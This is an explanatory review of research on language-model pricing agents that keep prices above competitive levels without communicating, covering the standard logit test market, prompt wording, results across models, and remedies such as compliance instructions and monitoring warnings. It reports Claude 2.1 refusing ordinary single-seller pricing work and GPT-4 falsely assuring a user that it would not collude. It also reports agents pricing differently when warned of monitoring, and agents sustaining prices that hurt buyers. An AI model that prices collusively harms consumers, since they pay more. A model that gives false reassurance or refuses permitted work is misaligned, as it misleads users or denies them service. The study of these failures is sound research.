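# Whether model developers or deploying firms should prevent collusive pricing by language-model agents

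## Tacit collusion and the parties who could prevent it

Tacit collusion occurs when rival sellers keep prices above the competitive level by reacting to each other's prices, without agreeing or communicating. In explicit collusion, rivals agree on prices, output or customers, in words or through an intermediary. Competition law prohibits explicit collusion but mostly allows tacit collusion.

Software has helped set airline fares and hotel rates for decades. Sellers have recently begun to use large language models to set prices. These are programs trained on very large amounts of text that respond in writing to written instructions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put such models in charge of two competing sellers in a simulated market and told each to maximise its seller's profit. Prices settled above the competitive level, though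 nobody had asked for that and the models could not exchange messages. The company that trains the model, the firm that uses it to set prices, or both could try to prevent this outcome.

### What a pricing agent does in each period

A pricing agent is a language model that ordinary software calls repeatedly. The experiments divide time into periods. At the start of each period, the software sends the model a text, called the prompt, and the model returns a text that ends in a price. A simulated market then calculates how much each seller sells, and the software adds the result to the next prompt. The model retains nothing between calls, so each prompt has to include everything the model should take into account.

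The prompt that Fish and colleagues use begins with the agent's main purpose, which is to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". It then gives the cost of producing one unit and a price above which no customer would buy. Next, it includes two short files of plans and insights that the model wrote in the previous period, and a record of the agent's price, sales and profit and the competitor's price for up to 100 past periods. The prompt ends with a template for the reply, which consists of observations, new text for the two files, and the chosen price as a bare number. It leaves out the formula that links prices to sales and the fact that the competitor is also a computer program. It contains no advice to retaliate against low prices or to avoid price wars.

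A sample prompt from the tenth period of one run contains little visible evidence of collusion. A unit costs \$1, and no customer would pay more than \$4.51. The plans file contains a proposal to stay \$0.25 to \$0.50 below the competitor's price. In round 5, the agent charged \$1.65 while the competitor charged \$2.25, and the agent sold 74.78 units for a profit of \$48.60. By round 8, both sellers were charging \$1.85. In round 9, both charged \$1.80, and the agent sold 40.83 units for a profit of \$32.66.

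Other researchers use simpler versions of the same loop. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) shows each agent only the last 20 periods and asks for a price, a plan and an insight, with the plan and the insight limited to 40 words each.

### The standard test market

Much of this research uses one artificial market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, chose it for experiments with Q-learning, an older trial-and-error algorithm that also reached high prices there, though only after hundreds of thousands of periods. In the usual version there are two sellers. When they charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller $i$ sells

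$$q_i = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

units and earns a profit of

$$\pi_i = (p_i - c)\, q_i .$$

Economists call this logit demand. One can picture 100 potential buyers who each buy from the first seller, the second, or neither. Here $a = 2$ is the quality of each product, and $a_0 = 0$ is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter $\mu = 0.25$ measures how differentiated the products are. When it is smaller, buyers switch more readily over a small price difference. Each unit costs $c = 1$ to make. The factor of 100 only makes the sales figures look natural to a language model.

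Two benchmark prices follow from these formulas. The Nash price is the price at which neither seller gains by changing its own price in a single round, and it serves as the competitive level. The monopoly price is the one that maximises the two sellers' combined profit. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives both. If $s$ is the share of the 100 buyers who buy from each seller when the two prices are equal, then

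$$p^N = c + \frac{\mu}{1-s}, \qquad p^M = c + \frac{\mu}{1-2s}.$$

The equations differ only in the $2s$. A competing seller who raises its price loses some buyers to its rival and others who choose to buy nothing. A monopolist who owns both products loses only the buyers who choose to buy nothing, because it keeps those who switch from one product to the other. Solving the equations numerically gives a Nash price of about 1.473, at which each seller earns 22.30, and a monopoly price of about 1.925, at which each earns 33.75.

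Researchers report results on a scale between these two points. The price index is

$$\frac{\bar p - p^N}{p^M - p^N},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average price. It equals 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. The profit gain applies the same formula to profits. If both sellers charge 1.70, the price index is (1.70 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473), or about 0.50. Each seller then earns about 30.42, which is a profit gain of 0.71. So a price only halfway up the scale already brings in most of the extra profit.

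| Price both sellers charge | Units each sells | Profit each earns | Price index | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (Nash) | 47.1 | 22.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 43.5 | 30.42 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 36.5 | 33.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.30 | 18.8 | 24.44 | 1.83 | 0.19 |

The last row shows why Lee reports both measures. Above the monopoly price, so many buyers leave that profit falls, so a low profit gain can accompany very high prices. Calvano and colleagues use Δ for the profit measure, while Garra uses it for the price measure. The benchmarks also change with the number of sellers, so raw prices from different experiments are not comparable. In Lee's market of four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

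### Why a seller leaves its price high

When both sellers charge the monopoly price, the most profitable cut for either one is to about 1.66. That raises its profit for the period from 33.75 to about 41.2 and lowers its rival's to about 20.1. If the sellers set prices only once, both would have reason to undercut, and prices would end up at the Nash level.

Repetition changes the sum. Suppose the rival answers the cut by dropping to the Nash price and staying there. The seller that cut gains about 7.4 once and then loses 11.45 in every later period, because it earns 22.30 where it could have gone on earning 33.75. Whether the cut is still worthwhile depends on how much the seller cares about later periods. Economists express this with a discount factor δ, the weight on next period's profit relative to this period's. Leaving the price high is the better choice when

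$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^{\text{cut}} - \pi^{\text{high}}}{\pi^{\text{cut}} - \pi^{N}} \;=\; \frac{41.2 - 33.75}{41.2 - 22.30} \;\approx\; 0.39 .$$

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove a condition of this form for a simplified game in which each seller chooses between one high price and the Nash price. For the test market itself, Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 40 per cent, which agrees with the figure above. Sellers who reprice every day easily meet this threshold, because they have little reason to value tomorrow's profit at much less than today's.

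The threat works only if the rival notices the cut. Keppo and colleagues extend their condition to a rival who detects a cut with probability ρ, and the threshold becomes

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^{\text{cut}} - \pi^{\text{high}}}{\pi^{\text{cut}} - \pi^{\text{high}} + \rho\,(\pi^{\text{high}} - \pi^{N})} .$$

If a rival detects only half of all price cuts in the test market, the threshold for sustaining collusion rises from 0.39 to about 0.56. Good data on competitors' prices therefore makes tacit collusion easier to sustain, though it also has ordinary uses.

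Language-model agents set higher prices when they are more patient, roughly as this theory predicts. Keppo and colleagues wrote the discount factor into the prompts of agents built on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pairs of agents with a discount factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of \$1.80, a price index of about 0.73. Pairs with a discount factor of zero, for which only the current period counted, settled at \$1.47. In one run, a patient agent wrote that a price of \$1.79 would avoid "a potential price war". A model's stated reasons may not match the computation behind its answer, so the prices are better evidence.

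High prices alone do not establish collusion in the economist's sense. Calvano and colleagues use the word only for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment. To test for such a scheme, they forced one of their Q-learning algorithms to cut its price. The other cut its own price in the next period, and in most cases both returned to the old level after five to seven periods. An algorithm might also overcharge because its estimate of demand is wrong, but they argue that sellers would soon discard such an algorithm. A seller has its own reasons to fix a tool that loses money by overcharging, but not one that earns 32 per period where competition would leave it 22.

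Tacit collusion doesn't require sellers to talk to each other. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) illustrates explicit collusion with two widget merchants who meet in a tavern to discuss raising their prices together, then drop the plan because price-fixing is illegal. The ban works on them because their scheme needs a meeting, which could have witnesses. Two sellers who each watch the other's price and expect a price cut to provoke another can reach the same prices without meeting, and an investigator would find no evidence except the prices.

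### From the model to the price tag

Up to three companies are involved when a language-model agent sets a price. The model developer trains and supplies the model. The pricing-software vendor builds a product on it and sells that product to the deploying firm, the seller whose prices the agent sets. Some deploying firms build on the model directly, without a vendor.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a template for agents of this kind that shows where one company's control ends and the next one's begins. *Building commerce agents with Claude*, which announces the template, describes companies that serve merchants as building and running agents on Claude, which puts those companies in the vendor's position. The technical documentation, *Commerce agent*, covers a merchant agent that can propose price changes. The software checks each proposal against guardrails, such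 as a maximum price move, and applies the change only after a person approves it outside the chat.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data; prompts and replies, if they pass through its own servers | The weights, and so the model's default behaviour for every customer |
| Pricing-software vendor | Its own prompts and settings; the prices and sales data that its customers feed in | The choice of model, the system prompt, the form in which the agent receives market data and returns prices, the limits on offer |
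| Deploying firm | Its own costs, sales and profit; its rivals' posted prices; the agent's prices and notes | The agent's goal and time horizon, the data it receives, minimum and maximum prices, human approval, whether to use an agent at all |

The system prompt in the middle row is the set of standing instructions the model receives before it acts. A deploying firm that builds its own agent writes these instructions itself.

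The developer has the most access to the model but knows the least about the market. Its model may price hotel rooms for one customer and garden hoses for another, and the prompt may not show what buyers would pay. If the developer releases the weights openly, it may not see how the model is used at all. Keppo and colleagues, for example, ran their DeepSeek agents on their own machines. One developer also may not supply a whole market. As Lee points out, vendors build on different companies' models, so two competing hardware shops may use pricing assistants built on models from different developers.

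The vendor's technical choices can determine whether prices stay above the competitive level. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared ways of connecting a model to a market in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller takes every buyer. In one design, the model set a single price each period after reading the raw list of past prices, including its rival's. Pairs of these agents could hold prices well above the competitive level. In another design, the model read a summary of its own past profits once every 25 periods and returned a set of probabilities, from which the software drew the actual prices. Pairs of these agents moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditing the prompt and the underlying model would not be enough, because the rest of the deployment also affects prices.

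The deploying firm knows its own costs and sales best, and it has some simple controls. Its prompt sets the agent's time horizon, which made the difference between a price of 1.80 and one of 1.47, and determines whether the agent sees its rivals' price history. Fish and colleagues note that many commercial pricing tools also let a firm set a minimum and a maximum price. In the test market, a maximum of 1.60 would keep the price index below 0.29, but a firm could choose that number sensibly only if it already knew roughly what the competitive price was. Anthropic's guardrails have a related gap, because limiting the size of each price move does not by itself limit the level that many small moves can reach. A person asked to approve a change from 1.79 to 1.80 has no obvious reason to object.

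The firm also gains from the high price, so it has little reason to look for collusion. It cannot see inside the model either. Keppo and colleagues remark that firms deploying these systems have no more insight into how they work than researchers do.

### No request to refuse

Developers already train their models to decline harmful requests. Broadly, they use many examples of such requests and reinforce refusals until the model also refuses similar requests that were not among the examples. The method depends on something in the request showing that it is harmful, as when a seller asks for help drafting a price-fixing agreement with a competitor.

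A seller whose agent colludes tacitly never asks it to collude. The seller tells the agent to maximise profit, which is what nearly every business wants from its prices, and the agent replies with a number such as 1.80. In the test market, that is well above the competitive (Nash) price. But if μ rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, buyers care more about which product they get and less about small price differences, and the Nash price becomes 1.80. The same reply to the same instruction is therefore collusive in the first market and competitive in the second, and the agent's prompt does not include μ. The sales record offers some clues to μ, since sales at different prices reveal something about demand, but once prices have settled, each new row looks much like the last and adds little.

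Asking the model whether it would collude does not help either. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, the OpenAI model used in their main experiment, whether it would lead a seller to collude with other sellers if it helped set prices. Its answer began, "No, I won't help you collude with other sellers or form a cartel." That is accurate about cartels, which need an agreement, but it has no bearing on what happens when two agents adjust to each other's prices over a few hundred periods. Two cautious competitors could both be reassured by the answer, act in good faith, and still overcharge their customers.

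Since refusal doesn't help with tacit collusion, the proposals target other points in the chain. The simplest is a compliance instruction in the prompt, which tells the agent to avoid collusion, obey competition law or expect monitoring. Anthropic's *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* advises always putting safety and legal rules in the system prompt, so a vendor or deploying firm that follows the guide already has a place for one. Experiments can test whether such an instruction changes prices.

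The developer could also alter the model itself, by further training or by intervening in its internal computations, so that it prices competitively even if the prompt doesn't tell it to. This would cover sellers who never think about collusion, including the good-faith merchants above. But the developer would have to specify the behaviour it wants without knowing the competitive price in any particular market.

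The last option is to make the deploying firm liable for the prices its agent charges and let it choose the means of control, such as a different prompt, a price cap, a different vendor or a human being. Liability would also give the firm a reason to look for collusion that currently makes it money. As the widget merchants illustrate, though, a court that looks for an agreement will usually find none.

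## Experiments in which no one asks for high prices

Fish and colleagues put two agents built on GPT-4 into the standard test market, gave both the same prompt and let them set prices for 300 periods. The agents could communicate only through those prices. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts and compared average prices over the last 50 periods of each run.

The researchers chose GPT-4 after trying five models in a market with a single seller. GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs, and none of the other four models found it in any run. This screening matters because a model that misprices without a competitor could also overcharge by mistake when it has one.

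### Two prompts that differ by a few words

Both prompts, P1 and P2, make long-run profit the top priority and include an instruction to explore many pricing strategies. P1 adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 instead encourages "risky or aggressive options" and states that undercutting a competitor "will typically lead to more product sold". P2 is therefore a competitive instruction, meaning text that points the agent towards undercutting, sales volume or short-run profit without mentioning the law. Neither prompt mentions price wars or how a competitor might react.

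With P2, the average price was 1.689 and each seller earned about 28.6 per period, which gives a price index of 0.48 and a profit gain of 0.55. Prices were higher under P1. In some runs they passed the monopoly price of 1.925, and combined profits came close to the monopoly level. The difference in prices is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.00001). The evidence for a difference in profits is weaker (p < 0.05), probably because sellers who overshoot the monopoly price lose profit. The reminder in P2 lowered prices, but sellers still earned more than half of the extra profit available to a cartel.

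To check whether P2 simply gave the agents useful information, the researchers asked fresh agents, 20 times with each prompt, whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Every answer was yes. P1 agents could state the fact, so the prompts must have changed how much weight the agents gave it when choosing a price. Garra found the same gap between P1 and P2 with the model DeepSeek-V3.1, though prices were lower and the P2 average fell below the Nash price.

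Fish and colleagues also paired a P1 agent with a P2 agent. Both still priced above the Nash level, but the P2 agent charged less and earned more than its rival. A seller using P1 who noticed this might rewrite its prompt, which would pull prices down. Two sellers who both use P1 would see no such gap, so they would have no reason to rewrite their prompts.

Wording had an even larger effect in an auction where two bidders valued an item equally and the higher bidder paid its own bid. One prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other included a reminder that higher bids win more often. Bidders given the first prompt kept an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, while those given the second kept 0.6 per cent, which is close to full competition. Both reminders are true, and a firm could include either one without intending collusion.

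### Planting a worry about price wars

The agents' written plans may help explain why P1 leads to higher prices. Of the 88,419 sentences in these plans, 239 mention a price war, and 221 of those are about avoiding one. About 60 per cent of the 221 come from P1 runs. But 221 is a small number of sentences, and a sentence in a plan may have no influence on the price the agent then sets.

To test this, Fish and colleagues invented a method they call implantation. They reset a finished run to just before one of periods 2 to 13 and replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence, such as one that begins "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". They also emptied the agent's file of insights, in case it contradicted the new plan. Then they asked the model for a price again and compared it with the price from the original run. Using three such sentences, 42 runs, two agents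 and 12 periods, they made 3,024 comparisons.

The planted worry raised prices by 0.039 on average. Four sentences about undercutting, tested in the same way in 4,032 comparisons, lowered them by 0.038. Fish and colleagues put each effect at about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, the gap between cost and the monopoly price, but that markup is 0.925, which makes each effect closer to 4 per cent.

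Emptying the insights file might have changed prices by itself, but both tests emptied it and prices moved in opposite directions, so the content of the sentences must have mattered. The effect is modest compared with the 0.216 by which P2 prices exceeded the Nash price. Each comparison also covers only one period, so the test can't show the cumulative effect of a worry that persists for 300 periods.

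The planted sentences changed prices most where the prompt had not already pushed them in the same direction. The worry about price wars raised prices by 0.058 in P2 runs but only 0.020 in P1 runs. The undercutting plans lowered prices by 0.050 in P1 runs and 0.025 in P2 runs. P1 therefore seems to have part of the effect of a warning about price wars, although it contains no such warning. Its instruction not to lose money would probably not look suspicious to a compliance officer.

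### Feared punishment and actual punishment

High prices are easier to explain if the agents really do punish price cuts. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depends on the two prices of the period before:

$$p_{i,t} = k_i + b\,p_{i,t-1} + r\,p_{j,t-1} + \text{error}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the agent's own price, $p_j$ is its rival's, and $k_i$ is a constant for each seller and run. The coefficient $r$ measures how strongly the agent follows its rival, and $b$ measures how slowly its own price changes. They found $r = 0.103$ and $b = 0.484$ for P1, and $r = 0.022$ and $b = 0.280$ for P2. They read the positive values of $r$ as consistent with reward and punishment, and the larger values under P1 as steeper reward and punishment.

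But the punishment is mild. When a rival cuts its price by ten cents, a P1 agent cuts by about one cent in the next period. If the rival's cut is permanent, the response builds up to $r/(1-b)$, or about two cents. If the same ratio held for the most profitable cut from the monopoly price, from 1.925 to 1.66, the other seller would eventually lower its price to about 1.87, and the seller that cut first would go on earning about 39 per period instead of 33.75.

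Either the agents respond to large cuts much more harshly than this average, or prices stay high because the agents act to avoid retaliation that mostly does not come. Some later evidence favours the second explanation. After the first 30 periods in Lee's four-seller markets, agents built on one of Google's Gemini models lowered their price after only 22 per cent of new undercuts, and agents built on Claude did so after 18 per cent.

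Calvano and colleagues use a strict definition of collusion, which requires agents to punish price cuts. Agents that stop reacting to price cuts would not meet it, even while their customers pay nearly the monopoly price.

### A newer OpenAI model

The GPT-4 runs date from December 2023 and January 2024. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment using GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, with high reasoning effort. They again did 21 runs of 300 periods, but only with P1.

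The average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72 (price indices of 0.70 and 0.55). Average profit was 27.19 and median profit was 29.19 (profit gains of 0.43 and 0.60). Two sellers who both charged 1.79 throughout would each earn about 32.5, so the low average profit suggests that prices in some runs rose well above the monopoly price or that the two sellers' prices diverged. Prices stayed above the competitive level despite two years of progress and much more reasoning. Because the replication leaves out P2, it doesn't show whether a reminder about undercutting still helps.

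### The same prompt in four developers' models

Lee changed the model and kept the prompt and the market fixed. The prompt is a shortened version of P1, which asks for the highest cumulative profit over the long run and doesn't mention undercutting, coordination or competitors' strategies. In September 2026, Lee used the cheapest model from each of four developers, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Lee ran each market 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The table covers the markets in which all four sellers used the same model (Nash price 1.33, monopoly price 2.05).

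| Model used by all four sellers | Average price | Price index | Profit gain | How the 20 runs ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 17 near monopoly profit, 3 in between |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 2.29 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 16 near monopoly profit, 4 far above the monopoly price |
| DeepSeek Flash (DeepSeek) | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 5 near monopoly profit, 5 in between, 10 near Nash |
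| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | 2.62 | 1.78 | −0.15 | 4 near monopoly profit, 14 far above the monopoly price, 2 below cost |

GPT-5 nano's sellers had a negative profit gain because their prices drifted upwards until buyers left the market, not because they competed. Buyers and sellers both lost. This looks more like incompetence than collusion, and GPT-5 nano would probably have failed the single-seller screening that Fish and colleagues used. The difference matters little to buyers, who on average did worse in the GPT and Gemini markets than they would have under a cartel.

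Part of the difference between models was there before the agents had seen any sales. Lee counted 220 openings for each model, and every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell for up to 30 periods and mostly settled at whatever level they had reached, so higher opening prices tended to lead to higher final prices. In four of the all-Gemini runs, all four sellers stayed at 3.00 throughout and earned less than half of the Nash profit, while describing a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

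The prices 3.00 and 2.50 came from the model's training and a prompt, not from a choice by the deploying firm. The prompt seems to contain nothing that suggests either price, although 2.50 is the midpoint of the range that Lee's prompt allows, so a different range might produce a different opening price. A developer could find a default like this with a handful of calls to the model, and only the developer can change the weights that produce it.

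A vendor who scanned the agents' notes for incriminating words would have flagged the wrong model. Across all of Lee's markets, DeepSeek agents used words such as "collude" or "collusion" in 34 per cent of periods, more than any other model's agents, but they charged the lowest prices when they faced each other. GPT agents used those words in 0.1 per cent of periods and charged the highest prices.

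Differences in patience are unlikely to explain Lee's results. *EconEvals* (2025), a follow-up by much the same team as the GPT-4 experiment, asked 16 models to choose between \$100 now and a larger sum later. Their choices implied annual interest rates between 3.8 and 11.4 per cent. For a seller who reprices daily, even the highest rate implies a discount factor of about 0.9997, well above the 0.39 needed to sustain the monopoly price in the two-seller market. If those choices carry over to pricing, all 16 models are patient enough. *EconEvals* also adapted the pricing experiment into a small test of collusiveness, with preliminary results. Fish and colleagues report that several models, including some in the Claude and Gemini series, set high prices in the test to varying degrees.

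Lee's experiment used one prompt and the cheapest model from each developer, which is too little to support Lee's claim that the propensity to collude is a fixed characteristic of the model. Lee also expects the ranking of models to change. DeepSeek's low figure does not necessarily extend to other DeepSeek models, since the pairs of patient agents that Keppo and colleagues built on a different one reached a price index of about 0.73.

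### Sellers with different models

Lee also mixed models in the same market, and the results do not follow from tests in which every seller used the same model. Four DeepSeek sellers had a profit gain of 0.24. Replacing two of them with Gemini agents raised the market's profit gain to 0.73. Replacing two with Claude agents raised it to 0.33, though a market of only Claude sellers had reached 0.79. When each seller used a different model, the profit gain was 0.02. Most of these effects are not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The lower profit gain in the fully mixed market is the best supported, since it passes one of the corrected tests.

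The sellers whose agents kept prices up gained less than their competitors. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. Charging six cents less gave the DeepSeek sellers a profit gain of 0.87, against 0.59 for the Gemini sellers. DeepSeek could have tested its model against itself, found fairly competitive prices and released it in good conscience, and its customers would still have received most of the benefit from the high prices that another developer's model set by default.

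### The same model in different set-ups

Bichler and colleagues roughly reversed Lee's experiment by keeping the kind of model fixed and changing what the software showed it and how it replied. Their first design, which was close to that of Fish and colleagues, showed the agent a raw list of past prices. In the standard test market, this design produced prices close to the monopoly level.

Prices stayed at the monopoly level whether the agent chose from a list of 21 prices or returned a probability for each of them. Changing the agent's information lowered prices. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the price index, as did replacing the raw list with a summary, and making both changes lowered it further. When Bichler and colleagues combined both changes with probabilities and an update only every 50 periods, the index fell to 0.13. Each figure comes from only five runs, and individual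 runs varied widely, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

The agents also wrote about their opponent far less often when they received summaries and couldn't see rival prices. Only 3 to 6 per cent of their notes discussed the opponent, compared with at least 96 per cent when they received raw lists and could see rival prices. Agents that can't see a rival's prices have less information on which to base concerns about price wars.

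Hiding rivals' prices does not always keep prices competitive. In one run in a market where the cheaper seller takes every buyer, one agent could not see the prices of its rival, which often charged close to the maximum. Because the first agent still made sales at higher prices, it raised its prices towards its rival's. It earned 71 per cent of the profit over the last 100 periods, and prices stayed well above the competitive level.

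These choices belong to the vendor, or to a deploying firm that builds its own agent. The differences Lee found between models therefore apply to one set-up, and another set-up might shrink them or change the models' ranking. Bichler and colleagues tried a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI, in a few single runs, and prices were also high. But determining how much of an overcharge comes from the developer's choices and how much from the deployer's would require testing many models in many set-ups, which neither experiment does.

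### Dividing the market

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing the market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two agents decide how much to produce of each of two products, a setup economists call Cournot competition. Each product's price was $100 - Q/2$, where $Q$ was the total quantity of that product. In the main version, one firm could make the first product for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed.

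If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product it can produce at lower cost and 27 of the other, and both prices are about 63. If each firm instead makes only its lower-cost product and leaves the other to its rival, it makes 60 units and both prices rise to 70. Each firm's profit rises from about 1,440 to 1,800 per round. Each still has an incentive to break the arrangement, because re-entering its rival's market could earn it up to 200 more in that round.

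In a representative run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the agents divided the market completely, and neither returned to a product it had left. Buyers kept about 73 per cent of the benefit they would have had under competition, compared with about 67 per cent under a full monopoly in each product. The agents had no way to communicate, and nobody had told them to specialise. Some specialisation is efficient when costs differ, but the agents also divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50, where specialising gains almost no efficiency. Lin and colleagues tested six models, each against a copy of itself. Many divided the market, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt buyers, so the harm again depended on the model.

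Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, ran a similar market with Google's Gemini and varied the wording of the prompt. In one prompt, they told each firm to outperform its competitor, dominate the market and use aggressive tactics. In the other, they referred to efficient decisions and balancing supply and demand. The two agents split the products between them after two rounds with the efficiency prompt, and had partly specialised by round five with the aggressive one. Jain and Kiran describe only one ten-round path for each prompt, and the prompts differ in almost every line, so this is weak evidence about the effect of any particular word. It is consistent with the results for P1 and P2, however, and few companies would think to remove "efficient" from a prompt.

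### What the deploying firm could have known

Since patience helps to sustain high prices, a firm that wants competitive prices might tell its agent to care less about the future. Fish and colleagues tested this by rewriting P2 to say that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later." Over 12 runs, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 before the change. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars as under P2, perhaps because any mention of the future drew attention to it. But when Keppo and colleagues gave DeepSeek agents a numerical discount factor of zero, the price fell to the competitive level. A firm could not have told from the wording which of these instructions would work.

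The firm could instead ask the model, like the well-meaning merchant whom GPT-4 falsely assures that it won't help with collusion. Fish and colleagues treat that reassurance as sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. A stricter model would not necessarily be more useful. In the single-seller screening, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once objecting that pricing advice could "take advantage of consumers", even though that market had no competitor to collude with.

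Many firms won't write their pricing agents' instructions themselves. In January 2024, OpenAI announced a store where users share ready-made versions of ChatGPT, and Fish and colleagues found pricing assistants among them. Two competing shops could pick the same assistant and unknowingly run identical instructions.

Testing is more promising. Jain and Kiran recommend that firms simulate a market with several versions of the prompt before they let an agent set real prices. This need not cost much, since Garra's experiments cost roughly \$100 in total, and it weakens the excuse that nobody could have foreseen the problem. But a firm has to supply a demand curve and a rival for the simulation, and it usually doesn't know its rival's model or prompt. In Lee's markets, swapping the model behind two of the four sellers raised the profit gain from 0.24 to 0.73. A shop that tested its DeepSeek agent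 only against copies of that agent would have missed this effect. A developer or a large vendor could afford to test against many rivals' models, in many markets, before any shop bought the product.

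## Experiments that tell agents not to collude

The easiest remedy is a compliance instruction, which a vendor or deploying firm can add to the prompt without changing the model or knowing the competitive price. Four research teams have tried it, three in the standard test market and one in the quantity-setting market that Lin and colleagues used. The resulting prices ranged from near cost to above the monopoly level.

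### An instruction that worked too well

Keppo and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with five runs per condition. A run lasted up to 1,000 periods and ended early once the two prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods. Patient pairs, whose prompts set a discount factor of 0.95, settled at an average price of 2.312. When the researchers told the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the average price fell to 1.044, about four cents above cost.

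The demand settings match those of the test market, so the usual benchmarks apply. The one exception is that sales are shares of one buyer instead of 100, so profits must be multiplied by 100 to be comparable. The instruction lowered the price index from 1.86 to −0.95.

Keppo and colleagues call the instruction "remarkably effective", and it did help buyers, but it left sellers with very little profit. Two sellers who both charge 1.044 earn about 2.2 each per period, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price. Either could more than triple its profit by raising its price to about 1.33, even if the other stayed put, so this is not competitive pricing in the economist's sense. A firm that checked its accounts would be unlikely to keep the instruction, given how much profit it was losing.

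Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini's price of 2.312 was also a poor choice. It drives away so many buyers that each seller earns about 23.9, barely more than under competition. The instruction seems mostly to have switched the model from pricing too high to pricing too low.

One pair did land close to the competitive price when one agent saw both sellers' past prices and the other saw only its own records. The instruction lowered their average price from 2.087 to 1.444, a price index of −0.06, at which each seller would earn about 21. Perhaps an agent that can't see its rival's price cuts can't respond with its own, so prices never fall to cost, but with only five runs this is a guess. The pair also took 623 periods on average to settle, or about 20 months for a shop that reprices daily.

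### Lower profits and higher prices

Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and IBM got nearly the opposite result in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They ran each version of the prompt 20 times, with 300 periods per run, and averaged the results over all 300 periods. They began each price history with an invented round in which both prices were within five cents of the Nash price, to see whether agents would drift away from competition.

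The only goal in the default prompt is the highest long-run profit. The compliance version adds an instruction to "avoid both intentional and tacit collusion with competitors to maintain a competitive market". With that addition, the profit gain fell from 0.442 to 0.188, but the average price rose from 1.669 to 1.900, almost the monopoly price.

Profit and price can move in different directions like this because profit falls once prices pass the monopoly level. Two sellers who both charge 1.53 have a profit gain of about 0.19, and so do two sellers who both charge 2.30. The profit gain alone doesn't distinguish these two markets, although buyers pay about 50% more in the second.

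In the compliance runs, prices must also have varied widely, either over time or between sellers and runs. Two sellers charging a steady 1.90 would have earned about 33.7 each, nearly the full monopoly profit. These sellers earned 24.4 each, down from 27.4 with the default prompt, and sold 34.8 units each, down from 43.5. The reported 95 per cent intervals suggest that the rise in price is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in profit could be.

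Longer instructions did no better. The average price was 1.957 with a warning that penalties could be catastrophic for the business, and 2.068 with a Wikipedia passage on how cartels work. The Mila and IBM researchers attribute this to "context rot", the tendency of models to perform worse as their prompts get longer. The Wikipedia passage may also have done harm because it lists what a cartel needs to succeed, including monitoring its members and punishing those who break the agreement, and a weak model might take the list as advice.

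This model is weak at pricing. In a single-seller version of the market, its agents captured only 72 per cent of the available profit when told to maximise profit, but 88 per cent when told to maximise demand. An agent that can't find the best price when it has no competitor probably can't work out the competitive price either.

The same instructions worked much better in GPT-5.4, a far more capable OpenAI model. With the default prompt, GPT-5.4 agents charged 1.554 on average, a price index of 0.18. All three compliance versions of the prompt, including the one with the Wikipedia passage, lowered the average to 1.474, within a tenth of a cent of the Nash price. The finding in the paper's abstract that tacit collusion persists in DeepSeek agents despite instructions not to collude does not extend to GPT-5.4.

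However, the invented opening round gave GPT-5.4 prices close to the Nash price, so an agent could comply by staying where it started. Real sellers often hand pricing to an agent in a market where prices are already established and possibly high. None of the four experiments began from an established high price, so they don't show whether an instruction can end existing collusion.

### Warnings about monitoring

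A compliance instruction can also warn of surveillance without forbidding anything. The Mila and IBM researchers told their DeepSeek agents that the government was monitoring them for collusion. Warning agents that their behaviour was monitored lowered the average price from 1.669 to 1.619, and warning them that both their behaviour and thoughts were monitored lowered it to 1.566. When the warning mentioned only thoughts, the average price was 1.716, slightly above 1.669, but that difference could be chance.

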